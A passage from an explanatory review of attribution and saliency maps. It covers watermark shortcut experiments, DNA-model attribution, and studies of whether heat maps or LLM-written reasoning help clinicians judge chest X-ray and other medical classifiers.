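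| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Shortcut model, no warning | Shortcut model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods helped people reject the shortcut model if they hadn't been warned, and that only TCAV helped those who had. That is right if the aim is for people to reject the model. But SmoothGrad users rated the shortcut model a point lower than the sound one, while people without explanations gave it a 4. The maps seem to have caused some doubt, but not enough to keep a faulty model out of a hospital.

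Maps are therefore easier to use for checking a suspected shortcut than for finding an unknown one. If a developer suspects a hospital tag, they can choose X-rays that have the tag and make maps for the class associated with it, as the group advises. Even a faithful map can't highlight a tag that isn't in the X-ray. A developer who suspects nothing has to come across the right images by chance, and then realise that the highlighted spot is a problem.

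### Does the watermark light up because the model uses it?

Even when a map highlights a real shortcut, the shortcut may not be the reason for the highlight. Clark and colleagues tested this in February 2026 with an experiment closely modelled on the horse tag. They took 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs and made three versions of the dataset by adding a translucent white logo near the top of some pictures:

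- In the shortcut version, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had the watermark.
- In the balanced version, 50% of each had it, so it carried no information about the class.
- In the third version, no picture had it.

They trained convolutional networks on each version, with five random splits of the data and five networks per split. They measured performance with the AUROC, the probability that a random dog gets a higher "dog" score than a random cat. Guessing gives 0.5, and the watermark alone would give 0.80 in the shortcut version.

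| Trained on | Tested on shortcut data | Tested on balanced data | Tested without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut data | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Balanced data | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| No watermarks | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The networks trained on the shortcut data had learned to use the watermark, since their AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when it stopped being informative. The networks trained on balanced data performed equally well in every test. A useful map should let a developer tell the two apart.

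Clark and colleagues made maps with five methods: Deconvolution (a relative of Guided Backpropagation), Integrated Gradients, Gradient SHAP and two versions of LRP. For each map, they divided the average size of the scores on the watermark's pixels by the average over the whole picture. A result of 2 means that the watermark's pixels got twice as much importance as the average pixel. These are the averages for pictures of cats with the watermark added:

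| Method | Shortcut networks | Balanced networks | Networks that never saw a watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.38 | 1.36 | 1.82 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.89 | 1.72 | 2.44 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.87 | 1.70 | 2.38 |
| LRP, ε-rule | 1.97 | 1.76 | 2.32 |
| LRP, αβ-rule | 2.11 | 1.77 | 3.18 |

All five methods highlighted the watermark in all three kinds of network, most strongly in the networks trained without it. An edge detector scored 1.79 on the same pictures. In pictures without the watermark, the same pixels mostly scored between 1.0 and 1.2.

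The group then calculated how much of the variation in these results each factor explained (R²). The presence of the watermark in the picture explained 45% to 67%, depending on the method, but whether the network had learned the watermark as a shortcut or as uninformative explained only 2% to 3%. The second figure matters more, because even a perfect method would highlight a watermark more when one is present.

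The 3% compares only the shortcut and balanced networks, so it doesn't mean that training made no difference. With the third kind of network included, training explained 8% to 31%. But most of that comes from the extra attention to an unfamiliar watermark, and that attention would mislead a developer looking for a shortcut.

Brightness explains part of the result. When the group reversed the colour coding, so that dark pixels had high values, the pictures looked the same and the networks did equally well, but Gradient SHAP and the ε-rule now gave the watermark less importance than the same pixels without it. Integrated Gradients did too, except for the networks that had never seen a watermark. A baseline of zeros stands for black in the usual coding and white in the reversed one, so a white logo is far from the baseline in the usual coding and close to it in the reversed one. Deconvolution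 and the αβ-rule highlighted the watermark under both codings, so its sharp edges are a more likely cause for those two methods.

A second experiment gave similar results for the lightness of a whole picture. The group darkened half the animals and lightened half the vehicles in a set of 30,000 photographs. The AUROC of networks trained on these pictures fell from 0.97 to 0.64 on balanced data, an even larger drop than with the watermark. Every method except Deconvolution gave lightness more importance in bright pictures and less in dark ones, whichever data the network was trained on.

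Clark and colleagues conclude that the maps mainly reflect how conspicuous something is in the test image and are largely independent of the model. The first claim is well supported for these networks and settings, but the claim of independence goes beyond what the experiment supports, for two reasons.

One limitation is that the researchers dropped the signs of the scores before measuring anything. In the randomisation tests by Adebayo's group, the signs were the part of an Integrated Gradients map that depended most on the model. The watermark should count towards "dog" quite consistently in a shortcut network, but it might not in a balanced one. The experiment can't show whether signed maps would have distinguished the two networks.

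The other is that a network can respond to a watermark without using it as a shortcut. The networks trained without watermarks did worst when most of the watermarks were on dogs, so the watermark seems to have made them less likely to classify a picture as a dog. A balanced network may use the watermark as a suppressor, to work out what lies beneath it. In both cases, a faithful map should highlight the watermark to some extent. Removing the watermark from each picture and measuring the change in the class score would have shown how far the maps were wrong about the networks.

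Neither point helps a developer who sees a highlighted watermark on an ordinary unsigned map. Integrated Gradients averaged 1.89 when the network relied on the shortcut and 1.72 when it didn't, a difference too small to see.

If an uninformative tag can also be highlighted, as in this experiment, the highlighted corner in the horse pictures was weak evidence that the classifier used the tag. The conclusion about the horses still stands, because Lapuschkin's group cut the tag out and pasted it onto a car. The deep network's maps also support this conclusion, since they highlighted the horse and rider in the same pictures. If only the tag's appearance mattered, both models' maps should have highlighted the tag. But the two models were of very different kinds, and Clark and colleagues tested only convolutional networks, so this comparison can't rule out that the tag was highlighted partly because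 it was conspicuous.

No one seems to have published a direct reply to Clark and colleagues by early December 2026, but other researchers have planted shortcuts of varying strength. *Hide and Seek* (2026) adds a coloured block to between 0% and 100% of each class's training images, and checks whether attribution to real concepts falls as the classifier relies more on the block. This is a good design because it tests whether the maps change gradually as the model does.

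*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) similarly studies a patch that makes a network mistake ships for dogs. As the patch became more common in training, a growing share of the highest-scoring pixels fell inside it. But this method traces a prediction back to regions of the training images, so the share could have risen partly because more of those images had the patch.

A more practical response is to compare models instead of looking at one map. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) divides images into blocks, ranks the blocks by importance, and uses statistical tests to compare the rankings of three models over a whole dataset. A conspicuous watermark should raise its block's rank in every model, so a difference between models is better evidence of what each has learned. The method needs suitable comparison models, which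 a developer can often train but an outside auditor usually can't.

### Attribution on DNA

The strongest case for attribution in science comes from models that take DNA sequences as input. A DNA sequence is a string of the letters A, C, G and T. Proteins called transcription factors help switch genes on and off by attaching to short patterns in the sequence, called motifs. Biologists can measure where a protein attaches, but it is harder to work out which letters cause it to attach there and how neighbouring motifs affect one another.

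Avsec, Weilert and colleagues (2021), in *Base-resolution models of transcription-factor binding reveal soft motif syntax*, trained a network called BPNet to predict where four such proteins attach in mouse stem cells. BPNet predicts amounts rather than classes, but attribution works in the same way. They scored every letter with DeepLIFT. Another program, TF-MoDISco, then cut out the short stretches with high scores, grouped similar ones and averaged each group into a motif. SpRAy does much the same with pictures, but TF-MoDISco produces a pattern that a biologist can look up or test.

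The motifs included known ones, which helped check the method. The more interesting findings were about how motifs work together. The protein Nanog tended to attach at sites spaced about ten or eleven letters apart, which is one turn of the DNA helix. The network also predicted that some proteins help others attach more than the others help them. The group used CRISPR, a gene-editing tool, to change individual DNA letters in living cells, and the changes in binding confirmed this one-sided cooperation.

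De Almeida, Reiter and colleagues (2022) later did such tests on a larger scale. They trained a network called DeepSTARR to predict how strongly pieces of fruit fly DNA activate genes. Attribution scores suggested that the same motif could matter a lot in one place and little in another, depending on the letters around it and its distance from other motifs. The group tested more than 40,000 natural and altered sequences from flies and humans, and the results supported these rules. They also designed new sequences that worked as intended.

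AlphaGenome, a 2025 model from Google DeepMind, takes up to a million DNA letters as input. Its developers changed letters one at a time and recorded the effect on the output, which is a form of occlusion. The results suggested that mutations linked to a type of leukaemia create a new attachment site for a protein called MYB, as laboratory work had already found.

Attribution has several advantages with DNA that it lacks with photographs. Every letter is a meaningful unit, and no letter is brighter than another, so nothing stands out the way a white logo does in a photograph. A motif occurs thousands of times across the genome, so averaging over its occurrences can remove much of the noise in single maps. Biologists already know many motifs from other experiments.

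The biggest advantage is that a change to the input corresponds to a change researchers can make in a cell. Editing one letter of the sequence leaves the others unchanged, whereas a patient who stops smoking changes in many ways at once. Since the sequence affects where a protein attaches and not the other way round, an effect found by editing is causal.

DNA models can still learn shortcuts. Many experiments use an enzyme to cut DNA where it is accessible, but the enzyme cuts some sequences of letters more readily than others. A network trained on the results learns this bias too, and a faithful map will highlight it. Pampari, Shcherbina and colleagues (2024) designed one part of their model, ChromBPNet, to learn the enzyme's bias separately, so that the rest could learn what makes the DNA accessible. They could do this because biologists already knew about the bias.

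### From a map to a finding

In each successful case, someone got an idea from a map, turned it into a testable claim, then changed the input and observed the result. A developer checking an X-ray classifier could apply these steps as follows.

1. **Map.** Make maps for a few hundred X-rays from every hospital and class, and sort them into groups of similar ones. Keep the signs. Put an edge detector's output next to the maps, and if possible add maps from a second model trained on data without the suspected shortcut.
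2. **Hypothesis.** Write down what the feature is, which class it should affect and in which direction, such as "the left-side marker used by hospital B raises the score for COVID-19". "The model looks at the corner" is too vague to test.
3. **Controlled change.** Remove the marker from X-rays that have it, and add it to X-rays that don't. Do the same with many random patches of the same size. If the marker doesn't change the score more than the patches do, drop the hypothesis, however bright the corner was.
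4. **Retest.** Measure the model's performance on X-rays in which the marker is unrelated to the diagnosis. If it falls, the shortcut matters in practice. Then correct the data or the training, and repeat both the change and the test on the new model.

Before starting, the developer should also ask how the data were assembled, since DeGrave's group suspected a problem from that alone. Training a small model on only the borders or backgrounds of the images is another easy check that needs no map. If that model can predict the diagnosis, the data contain a shortcut, even if nobody has thought of it yet.

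Correcting the model can be harder than finding the fault. Delzer and Bender compared five correction methods when data was scarce and the shortcut was strong. Methods based on explanations generally did better than the others. The most consistent one adds counterfactual images to the training data, which are copies changed just enough to reverse the model's decision. Its success therefore isn't evidence for attribution maps. To use the other four, a developer must know which images contain the shortcut. Having few images that break the pattern also made it difficult to choose good settings or tell which corrected model was best, so a developer may have to collect more such images first.

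A scientist can follow the same steps, but the last one has to be a new measurement of the disease or the cell, preferably in an experiment that changes only the suspected cause.

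## Using maps to help doctors judge a classifier's advice

A doctor with a patient waiting has to decide whether to accept the classifier's answer, usually with little to go on but the scan, the answer and the map, whereas a developer or scientist can test what a map suggests before acting on it. The usual argument for showing doctors a map is that they will notice when the classifier has relied on the wrong part of the image and overrule it. Researchers have studied domain experts more in medicine than in any other field, mainly with X-rays. They have often asked whether maps mark the disease, and less often whether doctors make better decisions with them.

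### Do the maps mark the disease?

The best-known comparison is *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (2022), by Saporta, Gui and colleagues. They compared maps from seven attribution methods with the areas radiologists marked for ten findings, such as lung lesions, enlarged hearts and fluid around the lungs. The maps consistently did worse than the radiologists, according to Eurasia Review's *Common Approach To Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready For Prime Time*. Grad-CAM generally came closest, but it fell furthest behind on findings that were small or had complicated shapes. Some clinics were already using maps for quality control, but Pranav Rajpurkar, who helped lead the study, concluded that they weren't reliable enough to validate a model's decision about an individual patient.

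Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, found that the gap was still there. They trained a convolutional network and a transformer on X-rays from one American hospital, then tested both on new X-rays from that hospital, Stanford Hospital and two hospitals in Hanoi. For 520 findings at Stanford, the highest point of the Grad-CAM map fell inside the diseased area 57.5% of the time for the convolutional network and 38.1% for the transformer. Radiologists who marked one point per finding hit the area 88.8% of the time. The result depended heavily on the disease. At the training hospital, the convolutional network's maps hit an enlarged heart 96.4% of the time, but in Hanoi they hit thickening of the lung's lining only 5.3% of the time. An enlarged heart is easy to hit because it is large and always in much the same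 place.

Vision-language models, which handle images and text together, have similar problems. *XBench* (2025) tested seven and found that their maps located large findings reasonably well and small or diffuse ones poorly. In *Attention Without Grounding* (2026), no attribution method for such models put more than 22% of a map's total inside the area that radiologists had outlined. A lesion may fill much less than 22% of an X-ray, so that figure alone doesn't show that the maps are poor. But on another set of 637 cases, a model called MedGemma put only 3.7% of its attention inside the correct box, compared with 4.2% to 5.2% inside boxes placed elsewhere. Ordinary classifiers trained on chest X-rays did much better than chance on the outlined areas, so the test alone doesn't explain the poor results.

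A map may highlight the right place without depending much on the patient's X-ray. Fluid around the lungs tends to collect at the bottom, so a program that always highlighted the bottom of the lungs would often be right. A team at the International Institute of Information Technology in Hyderabad tested for this in an audit of four vision-language models: MAIRA-2, MedGemma and two versions of LLaVA. According to a Russian news report, *Медицинский ИИ научился рисовать красивые тепловые карты* (2026), the models' maps of typical cases were no more accurate than simple templates showing where each disease usually appears. Only MAIRA-2 and MedGemma beat the templates on unusual cases, where a map has to depend on the image to be right. A localisation study without such a template can therefore overstate how much a model's maps depend on the image.

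The team also compared its automatic measure with the opinions of two radiologists on 124 cases. MAIRA-2's maps overlapped best with the areas that radiologists had marked, but the two radiologists rated MedGemma's maps higher. The researchers told The New Indian Express that this could be because radiologists also examine the tissue around a lesion to judge how far the disease extends, so they may find a broader map more useful. Two radiologists are too few to settle which model has the better maps, but their ratings show that the map with the best overlap may not be the one doctors want.

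Neither ranking measures faithfulness. The Hyderabad team found that the maps became less accurate when it removed information about the diagnosis. Its principal investigator, Syed Faizan, suggested that the models may diagnose first and then use the diagnosis to place the map. If so, the map isn't independent evidence for the diagnosis. A model that wrongly diagnosed fluid around the lungs could still produce a clear map of where the fluid would be.

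### Why a map's position can't settle whether the answer is right

When a map doesn't highlight the disease, either the attribution method misrepresented the classifier or the classifier used something else. A doctor would want to know about the second case. In *Cross-modal triage network* (2026), experts graded 116 maps from a system that sorts chest X-rays by urgency. They found 54.3% acceptable and gave 26.7% the lowest grade, mostly because these maps highlighted pacemaker leads and other hardware instead of the disease.

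If the system had learned to use pacemaker leads as a shortcut, the lowest-graded maps were the most valuable in the set. But the maps may have highlighted the leads only because metal is bright on an X-ray, as happened with the white watermark on the cat and dog images. The grades don't show which explanation is correct.

A map can also highlight the diseased area when the classifier's answer is wrong. A white patch in the lung may be pneumonia, a tumour or a collapsed section of lung. If a classifier mistakes a tumour for pneumonia because of how the tumour looks, a faithful map will highlight the tumour precisely, which may reassure a radiologist. The triage system's maps were acceptable more than half the time, but in a separate check of 100 X-rays, its severity grades barely agreed with an independent radiologist's (0.14 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

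Chapagai and colleagues directly tested whether a classifier is more likely to be right when its map looks plausible. They measured each map's "enrichment", the share of the attribution inside the chest divided by the share of the picture the chest takes up. If the chest fills half the picture and gets 80% of the attribution, the enrichment is 1.6. They then tested how well enrichment separated correct positive findings from false alarms. False alarms were an important problem for their models, making up between 47% and 66% of positive findings, depending on the model and hospital.

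The table gives the results for Grad-CAM. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. "Confidence" is the distance between the model's score and the threshold for reporting a finding.

| Where the X-rays came from | Convolutional network: enrichment | Convolutional network: confidence | Transformer: enrichment | Transformer: confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training hospital | 0.484 | 0.646 | 0.524 | 0.660 |
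| Hanoi | 0.618 | 0.685 | 0.522 | at least 0.646 |

Enrichment carried much information only in Hanoi, and only for the convolutional network, and even there the model's confidence was more informative. Chapagai and colleagues also combined enrichment with two measures of the model's certainty, and their confidence intervals rule out an improvement of more than 0.011 on this scale for either model at any site.

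In Hanoi, adding enrichment made the convolutional network's error detector worse. At the training hospital, maps concentrated on the chest had gone with slightly more mistakes after the researchers adjusted for certainty, so their formula treated concentration as evidence against a finding. In Hanoi, the relationship was reversed. Doctors taught at one hospital to trust or distrust a certain kind of map could therefore be misled when they see another hospital's patients.

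In Hanoi, 56.6% of the convolutional network's positive findings were false alarms. Keeping only the half with the highest confidence would lower that share to 42.1%, compared with 50.3% for the half with the highest enrichment. Confidence is a single number that needs no extra computation.

Enrichment is a crude substitute for a radiologist's judgment. It measures only whether the attribution is in the chest, and fewer than 3% of the convolutional network's maps scored below a uniform map. A radiologist could also notice that a map highlights the wrong part of the lung. The maps changed completely when the researchers randomised the end of the network, so they did depend on what the model had learned.

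For many convolutional networks there is also a mathematical reason not to treat a strong map as extra support for a high score. Their last step averages each convolutional map A^k over its cells, multiplies the average by a weight w_k, and adds the results to a bias b. Doing the weighted sum first gives the same score S:

S = b + Σ_k w_k × average(A^k) = b + average(Σ_k w_k A^k)

The sum in the last bracket is, up to a constant factor, the Grad-CAM map before its negative cells are set to zero. This map is the class score, minus the bias, spread out over the picture. A doctor who sees a high score beside a vivid map is seeing much of the same evidence twice. The position of the bright cells adds information, but in this study it didn't help to identify errors.

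### Trials with clinicians

In the largest trial, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues asked 457 clinicians (doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants) to diagnose patients with sudden breathing failure from written case descriptions and chest X-rays. On their own, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. Advice from a standard model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, and the same advice with heat maps raised it by 4.4. The extra 1.5 points are small compared with the uncertainty in either figure.

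The team also gave the clinicians advice from deliberately biased models, such as one that diagnosed pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. This advice lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points. The maps highlighted areas that had nothing to do with the diagnosis, which gave the clinicians a chance to notice the bias, but showing the maps recovered only 2.3 points. That improvement wasn't statistically significant. The confidence interval ran from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so the maps may have helped somewhat, but they clearly didn't restore all the lost accuracy. This is a discouraging result from the most direct test of the argument for showing doctors maps.

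*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical images, 37 of them on attribution. Explanations improved understanding in 25 of the 33 studies that measured it and trust in 24 of 33, and clinicians found them useful in 20 of 22. The review also counts better decisions in 23 of 34 studies, but that figure doesn't always separate the effect of an explanation from the effect of the AI's advice.

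One of the 23 had 35 neurosurgeons grade brain tumours on 25 MRI scans, first alone, then with an AI's prediction, and then with SmoothGrad maps as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction and to 88.5% with the maps. The review cites the whole rise from 82.5% to 88.5% as a positive result, although accuracy rose only 0.8 points when the maps were added, which was not statistically significant. If every neurosurgeon graded every scan, 0.8 points is seven decisions out of 875. The neurosurgeons had also seen each scan twice before they got the maps, so a third look could account for some of that gain.

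When the maps led the neurosurgeons to change a decision, the change was for the worse 31% of the time. That is about two good changes for every bad one, which is better than chance, but few doctors would want to rely on a tool with that ratio unless they could tell the good changes from the bad.

Other relatively careful studies in the review also found little benefit. In one with 28 clinicians, accuracy in diagnosing breast cancer fell as the AI's explanations became more detailed. Colour-coded maps didn't improve the accuracy of 16 orthopaedists. The review also reports that 45 physicians in an emergency department that used Grad-CAM during the COVID-19 pandemic didn't change their diagnoses. This result is hard to interpret, because doctors who are already right have no reason to change anything. But the study was one of only four set in real or nearly real clinical work, and people may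 pay more attention to an AI when they know someone is testing it.

Another of those four, on narrowed neck arteries, reported significantly better diagnoses at three centres when doctors used an AI that showed Grad-CAM maps. Doctors may do better with some tools and tasks than with others. But showing that the maps helped would require comparing doctors' results using the same AI with and without them.

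Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting radiographers' interaction with Artificial Intelligence*, studied 12 British radiographers whose job includes writing diagnoses from X-rays. The radiographers looked at X-rays of arms, hands and shoulders, first without AI feedback, then with a Grad-CAM map, and then with the classifier's verdict of normal or abnormal. On abnormal examinations, they disagreed with the location the map highlighted 45.8% of the time, although their majority diagnosis matched the classifier's verdict in 26 of 30 examinations. Only two said the AI's feedback would change a decision.

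The radiographers trusted the system more when its map matched where they had already found the problem. But someone who trusts a map only when it matches their own reading won't use it to correct that reading. The study treated the radiographers' majority view as the correct diagnosis, so it can't show whether they were right to ignore the AI.

### Why small studies can look so positive

The median study in the review had 10 clinicians, and Ud Din and colleagues judged 31 of the studies to be at high risk of bias. Two of the studies in which accuracy improved with attribution maps had nine and four clinicians, and compared their diagnoses before and after they saw the maps. With that design, accuracy can improve because the clinicians look at the same scan a second time, even if the map is worthless.

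A better design includes fake maps. In *Attention-based Saliency Maps Improve Interpretability of Pneumothorax Classification* (2023), three radiologists looked for air between the lung and the chest wall in 160 X-rays. They judged each X-ray with the model's prediction, then again with a map. Most of the maps came from Grad-CAM or from a method for transformers, but ten were random patterns and ten were ideal maps made from outlines of the real disease. If random maps improve the second reading as much as real ones, the improvement comes from looking twice. Ten random maps are too few for a precise comparison, but most other studies of doctors have no such control.

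The choice of cases matters just as much. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit, but its participants received only correct advice. When all the advice is correct, anything that makes people trust the AI more will improve their accuracy, even a meaningless picture that looks scientific. Wrong advice could have different effects, according to the paper's discussion. A trial must include some wrong advice to detect over-reliance, which means accepting advice that should have been rejected.

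Only six of the 51 studies in the review explicitly tested safety in this sense. Two found a benefit, two found harm, and the other two found no effect or mixed results. In one of the studies that found harm, ten clinicians followed the AI 86% of the time, even though the researchers had deliberately included wrong predictions. Both studies that found a benefit used explanations designed to make doctors think again, rather than plain heat maps.

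Ud Din and colleagues also describe two experiments that they left out of their main count. In one, 92 radiologists made 2,760 decisions about mammograms, and heat maps didn't reduce their reliance on wrong suggestions, with or without added numerical details. The researchers made these explanations by hand, so a faulty attribution method can't explain the result. In the other, eye-tracking showed that physicians didn't look at explanations any longer when the AI's advice was unsafe. Doctors can't know in advance which advice is unsafe, so a map has to draw their attention when it is.

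### Named signs, similar cases and written reasoning

A heat map shows where evidence is but not what it is, so a natural remedy is to name the evidence. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025) built a system that classifies skin lesions as melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) or harmless moles. It learned from explanations that dermatologists had written. It names the signs it detects, such as those doctors use to recognise melanoma, and marks where they are.

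In the main experiment, 76 dermatologists each diagnosed 16 images, first with the AI's prediction alone and then with the explanations as well. Their average balanced accuracy, which gives melanomas and moles equal weight, rose from 79.9% to 82.7%. The improvement was statistically significant, but 20 dermatologists did worse with the explanations, while 34 did better and 22 did the same. One image out of 16 is about six percentage points, so the average gain is roughly one extra correct image for every two dermatologists.

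All of them had also already diagnosed the images before they saw the explanations. As with the neurosurgeons, we can't tell how much of the gain came from the explanations and how much from looking again. The gain is larger than the neurosurgeons' 0.8 points, but the tasks were different, so this doesn't show that naming signs works better than drawing maps.

Ud Din and colleagues describe two studies of prostate scans that offer a somewhat closer comparison. In one, ten radiologists rated attribution maps poorly, mainly because the maps marked the wrong places. In the other, seven radiologists did better with an interactive system based on medical concepts. But the studies used different systems and designs, and had only 17 radiologists between them. In another small study, six clinicians saw scores for named attributes together with typical examples, and their confidence rose for wrong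 predictions as well as right ones, which is evidence against concept-based explanations.

Similar examples helped the mushroom pickers, and they may help doctors too. In one study from the review, 16 clinicians improved from 78.8% to 80.9% when they saw similar past cases instead of a map of the current one. In another, ten clinicians had better accuracy and trust when they saw arguments for and against a diagnosis than when they saw a single prediction. The review calls examples the most consistently successful kind of explanation, but its strongest evidence is an experiment in which counterfactual images outperformed LIME and layer-wise relevance propagation among 118 people who weren't medical experts. The experiment is well designed, but it is weak evidence about radiologists, who may know from long experience what the alternative would look like.

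Language models can also write out their reasoning. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to four groups and gave each radiologist 20 published cases with scans. One group had no help. The others saw output from GPT-4 (first released in 2023): a single diagnosis, a list of five possible diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The group with step-by-step reasoning was 12.2 points more accurate than the group without help and 7.2 points more accurate than the group with a single diagnosis.

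This looks much better than any result from heat maps, but part of it comes from better advice. GPT-4 got 16 of the 20 diagnoses right, instead of 15, when asked to reason step by step. When the researchers looked only at cases that GPT-4 got right in every format or wrong in every format, the step-by-step group scored 94.0% and the single-diagnosis group 89.6%, and they found no significant effect of the reasoning. They rightly point out that this comparison leaves out the cases where the format could matter most, but in those cases one group also had better advice.

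Spitzer and colleagues suggest that written reasoning helps doctors spot errors, but their figures for how often radiologists followed the AI support only part of this claim.

| What the radiologists saw | Right diagnosis, correct explanation | Right diagnosis, flawed explanation | Wrong diagnosis, flawed explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 90.1% | 81.2% | 30.6% |
| Five possible diagnoses | 87.7% | 75.0% | 80.0% |
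| Step-by-step reasoning | 90.8% | 94.0% | 30.4% |

(The single diagnosis sometimes came with a few words of explanation.)

Step-by-step reasoning made radiologists much less likely to follow a wrong answer than a list of five diagnoses did, but it made almost no difference compared with a single diagnosis (30.4% against 30.6%). The clearest difference is in the middle column, where radiologists followed right answers more often even though the reasoning was flawed. The detail may have persuaded them, or they may have recognised the right diagnosis and ignored the rest. GPT-4 alone scored higher than every group of radiologists, so on these cases they would have done better to follow it every time.

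Written reasoning can be unfaithful too. In *Evaluating Reasoning Faithfulness in Medical Vision-Language Models using Multimodal Perturbations*, Moll, Graf and colleagues (2026) changed the text and images given to such models and found that their explanations often sound plausible without reflecting how the model reached its answer. But a doctor can check a written claim, such as "the left lung is smaller than the right", against the scan, which isn't possible with a coloured patch. If the claim is false, the doctor has a reason to doubt the answer, whether or not the model used the claim to reach it.

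### When would a map help?

An explanation improves decisions only if it makes doctors doubt wrong answers more often than right ones, and for an accurate classifier the difference has to be large. Suppose a classifier is right about 90 of 100 patients, and a doctor without maps accepts all its answers. With maps, the doctor corrects four of the ten wrong answers but also overrules five of the 90 right ones. The doctor has caught 40% of the errors and rejected fewer than 6% of the right answers, yet the number of correct diagnoses falls from 90 to 89. As classifiers improve, it gets harder for maps to help because there are fewer errors to catch.

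The check also has to be easier than making the diagnosis from scratch. A map that marks one spot on a wrist bone may let a doctor confirm or reject a fracture in a few seconds. If it marks a ring on the patient's finger, the mistake is obvious. But pneumonia and heart failure both affect the lungs, so a map that highlights the lungs fits either diagnosis, and the doctor still has to read the whole X-ray. If the classifier has missed a tumour and reports nothing, the doctor would have to search the whole image to find it.

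Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argue against explaining individual predictions in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021). They argue that even the brightest part of a heat map contains both useful and useless information, and that the map doesn't show which of it the model used. Doctors have to interpret the map themselves and tend to assume that the model used what they would have used, which can falsely reassure them about a particular patient. Ghassemi and colleagues prefer thorough testing of the model on many patients, and they see explanations as more useful to people who look for faults in a model.

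Defenders of explanations reply that doctors remain responsible for each patient and need some basis for accepting or rejecting advice. Ud Din and colleagues write in their introduction that clinicians must be able to validate predictions using their own medical knowledge. Chapagai and colleagues note that international guidance on trustworthy medical AI includes explainability among its six principles. Testing can show that a model is right 90% of the time, but not whether a particular patient is among the other 10%. Defenders can also fairly say that the failures of heat maps don't prove that every kind of explanation fails.

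Doctors do need help judging a classifier's advice, but heat maps don't seem to provide it. The convolutional network from Chapagai's team detected 42.4% of cases of fluid in the lungs at the hospital where it was trained, but only 0.8% at Stanford. It still ranked the Stanford patients quite well, and the main problem was that the threshold for reporting the condition didn't suit them. A hospital could discover this problem by testing the model on a few hundred of its own X-rays with known diagnoses. Heat maps of the positive findings wouldn't reveal it, because the model would report no finding to explain for nearly all the patients with the condition.

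A hospital that still wants to show maps can test them in the same way. It can show some doctors the AI's answer and confidence, and show others a map as well, on cases that include a realistic share of wrong answers. It should count how often each group accepts wrong advice and how often it rejects right advice, since a map can reduce one kind of error and increase the other.
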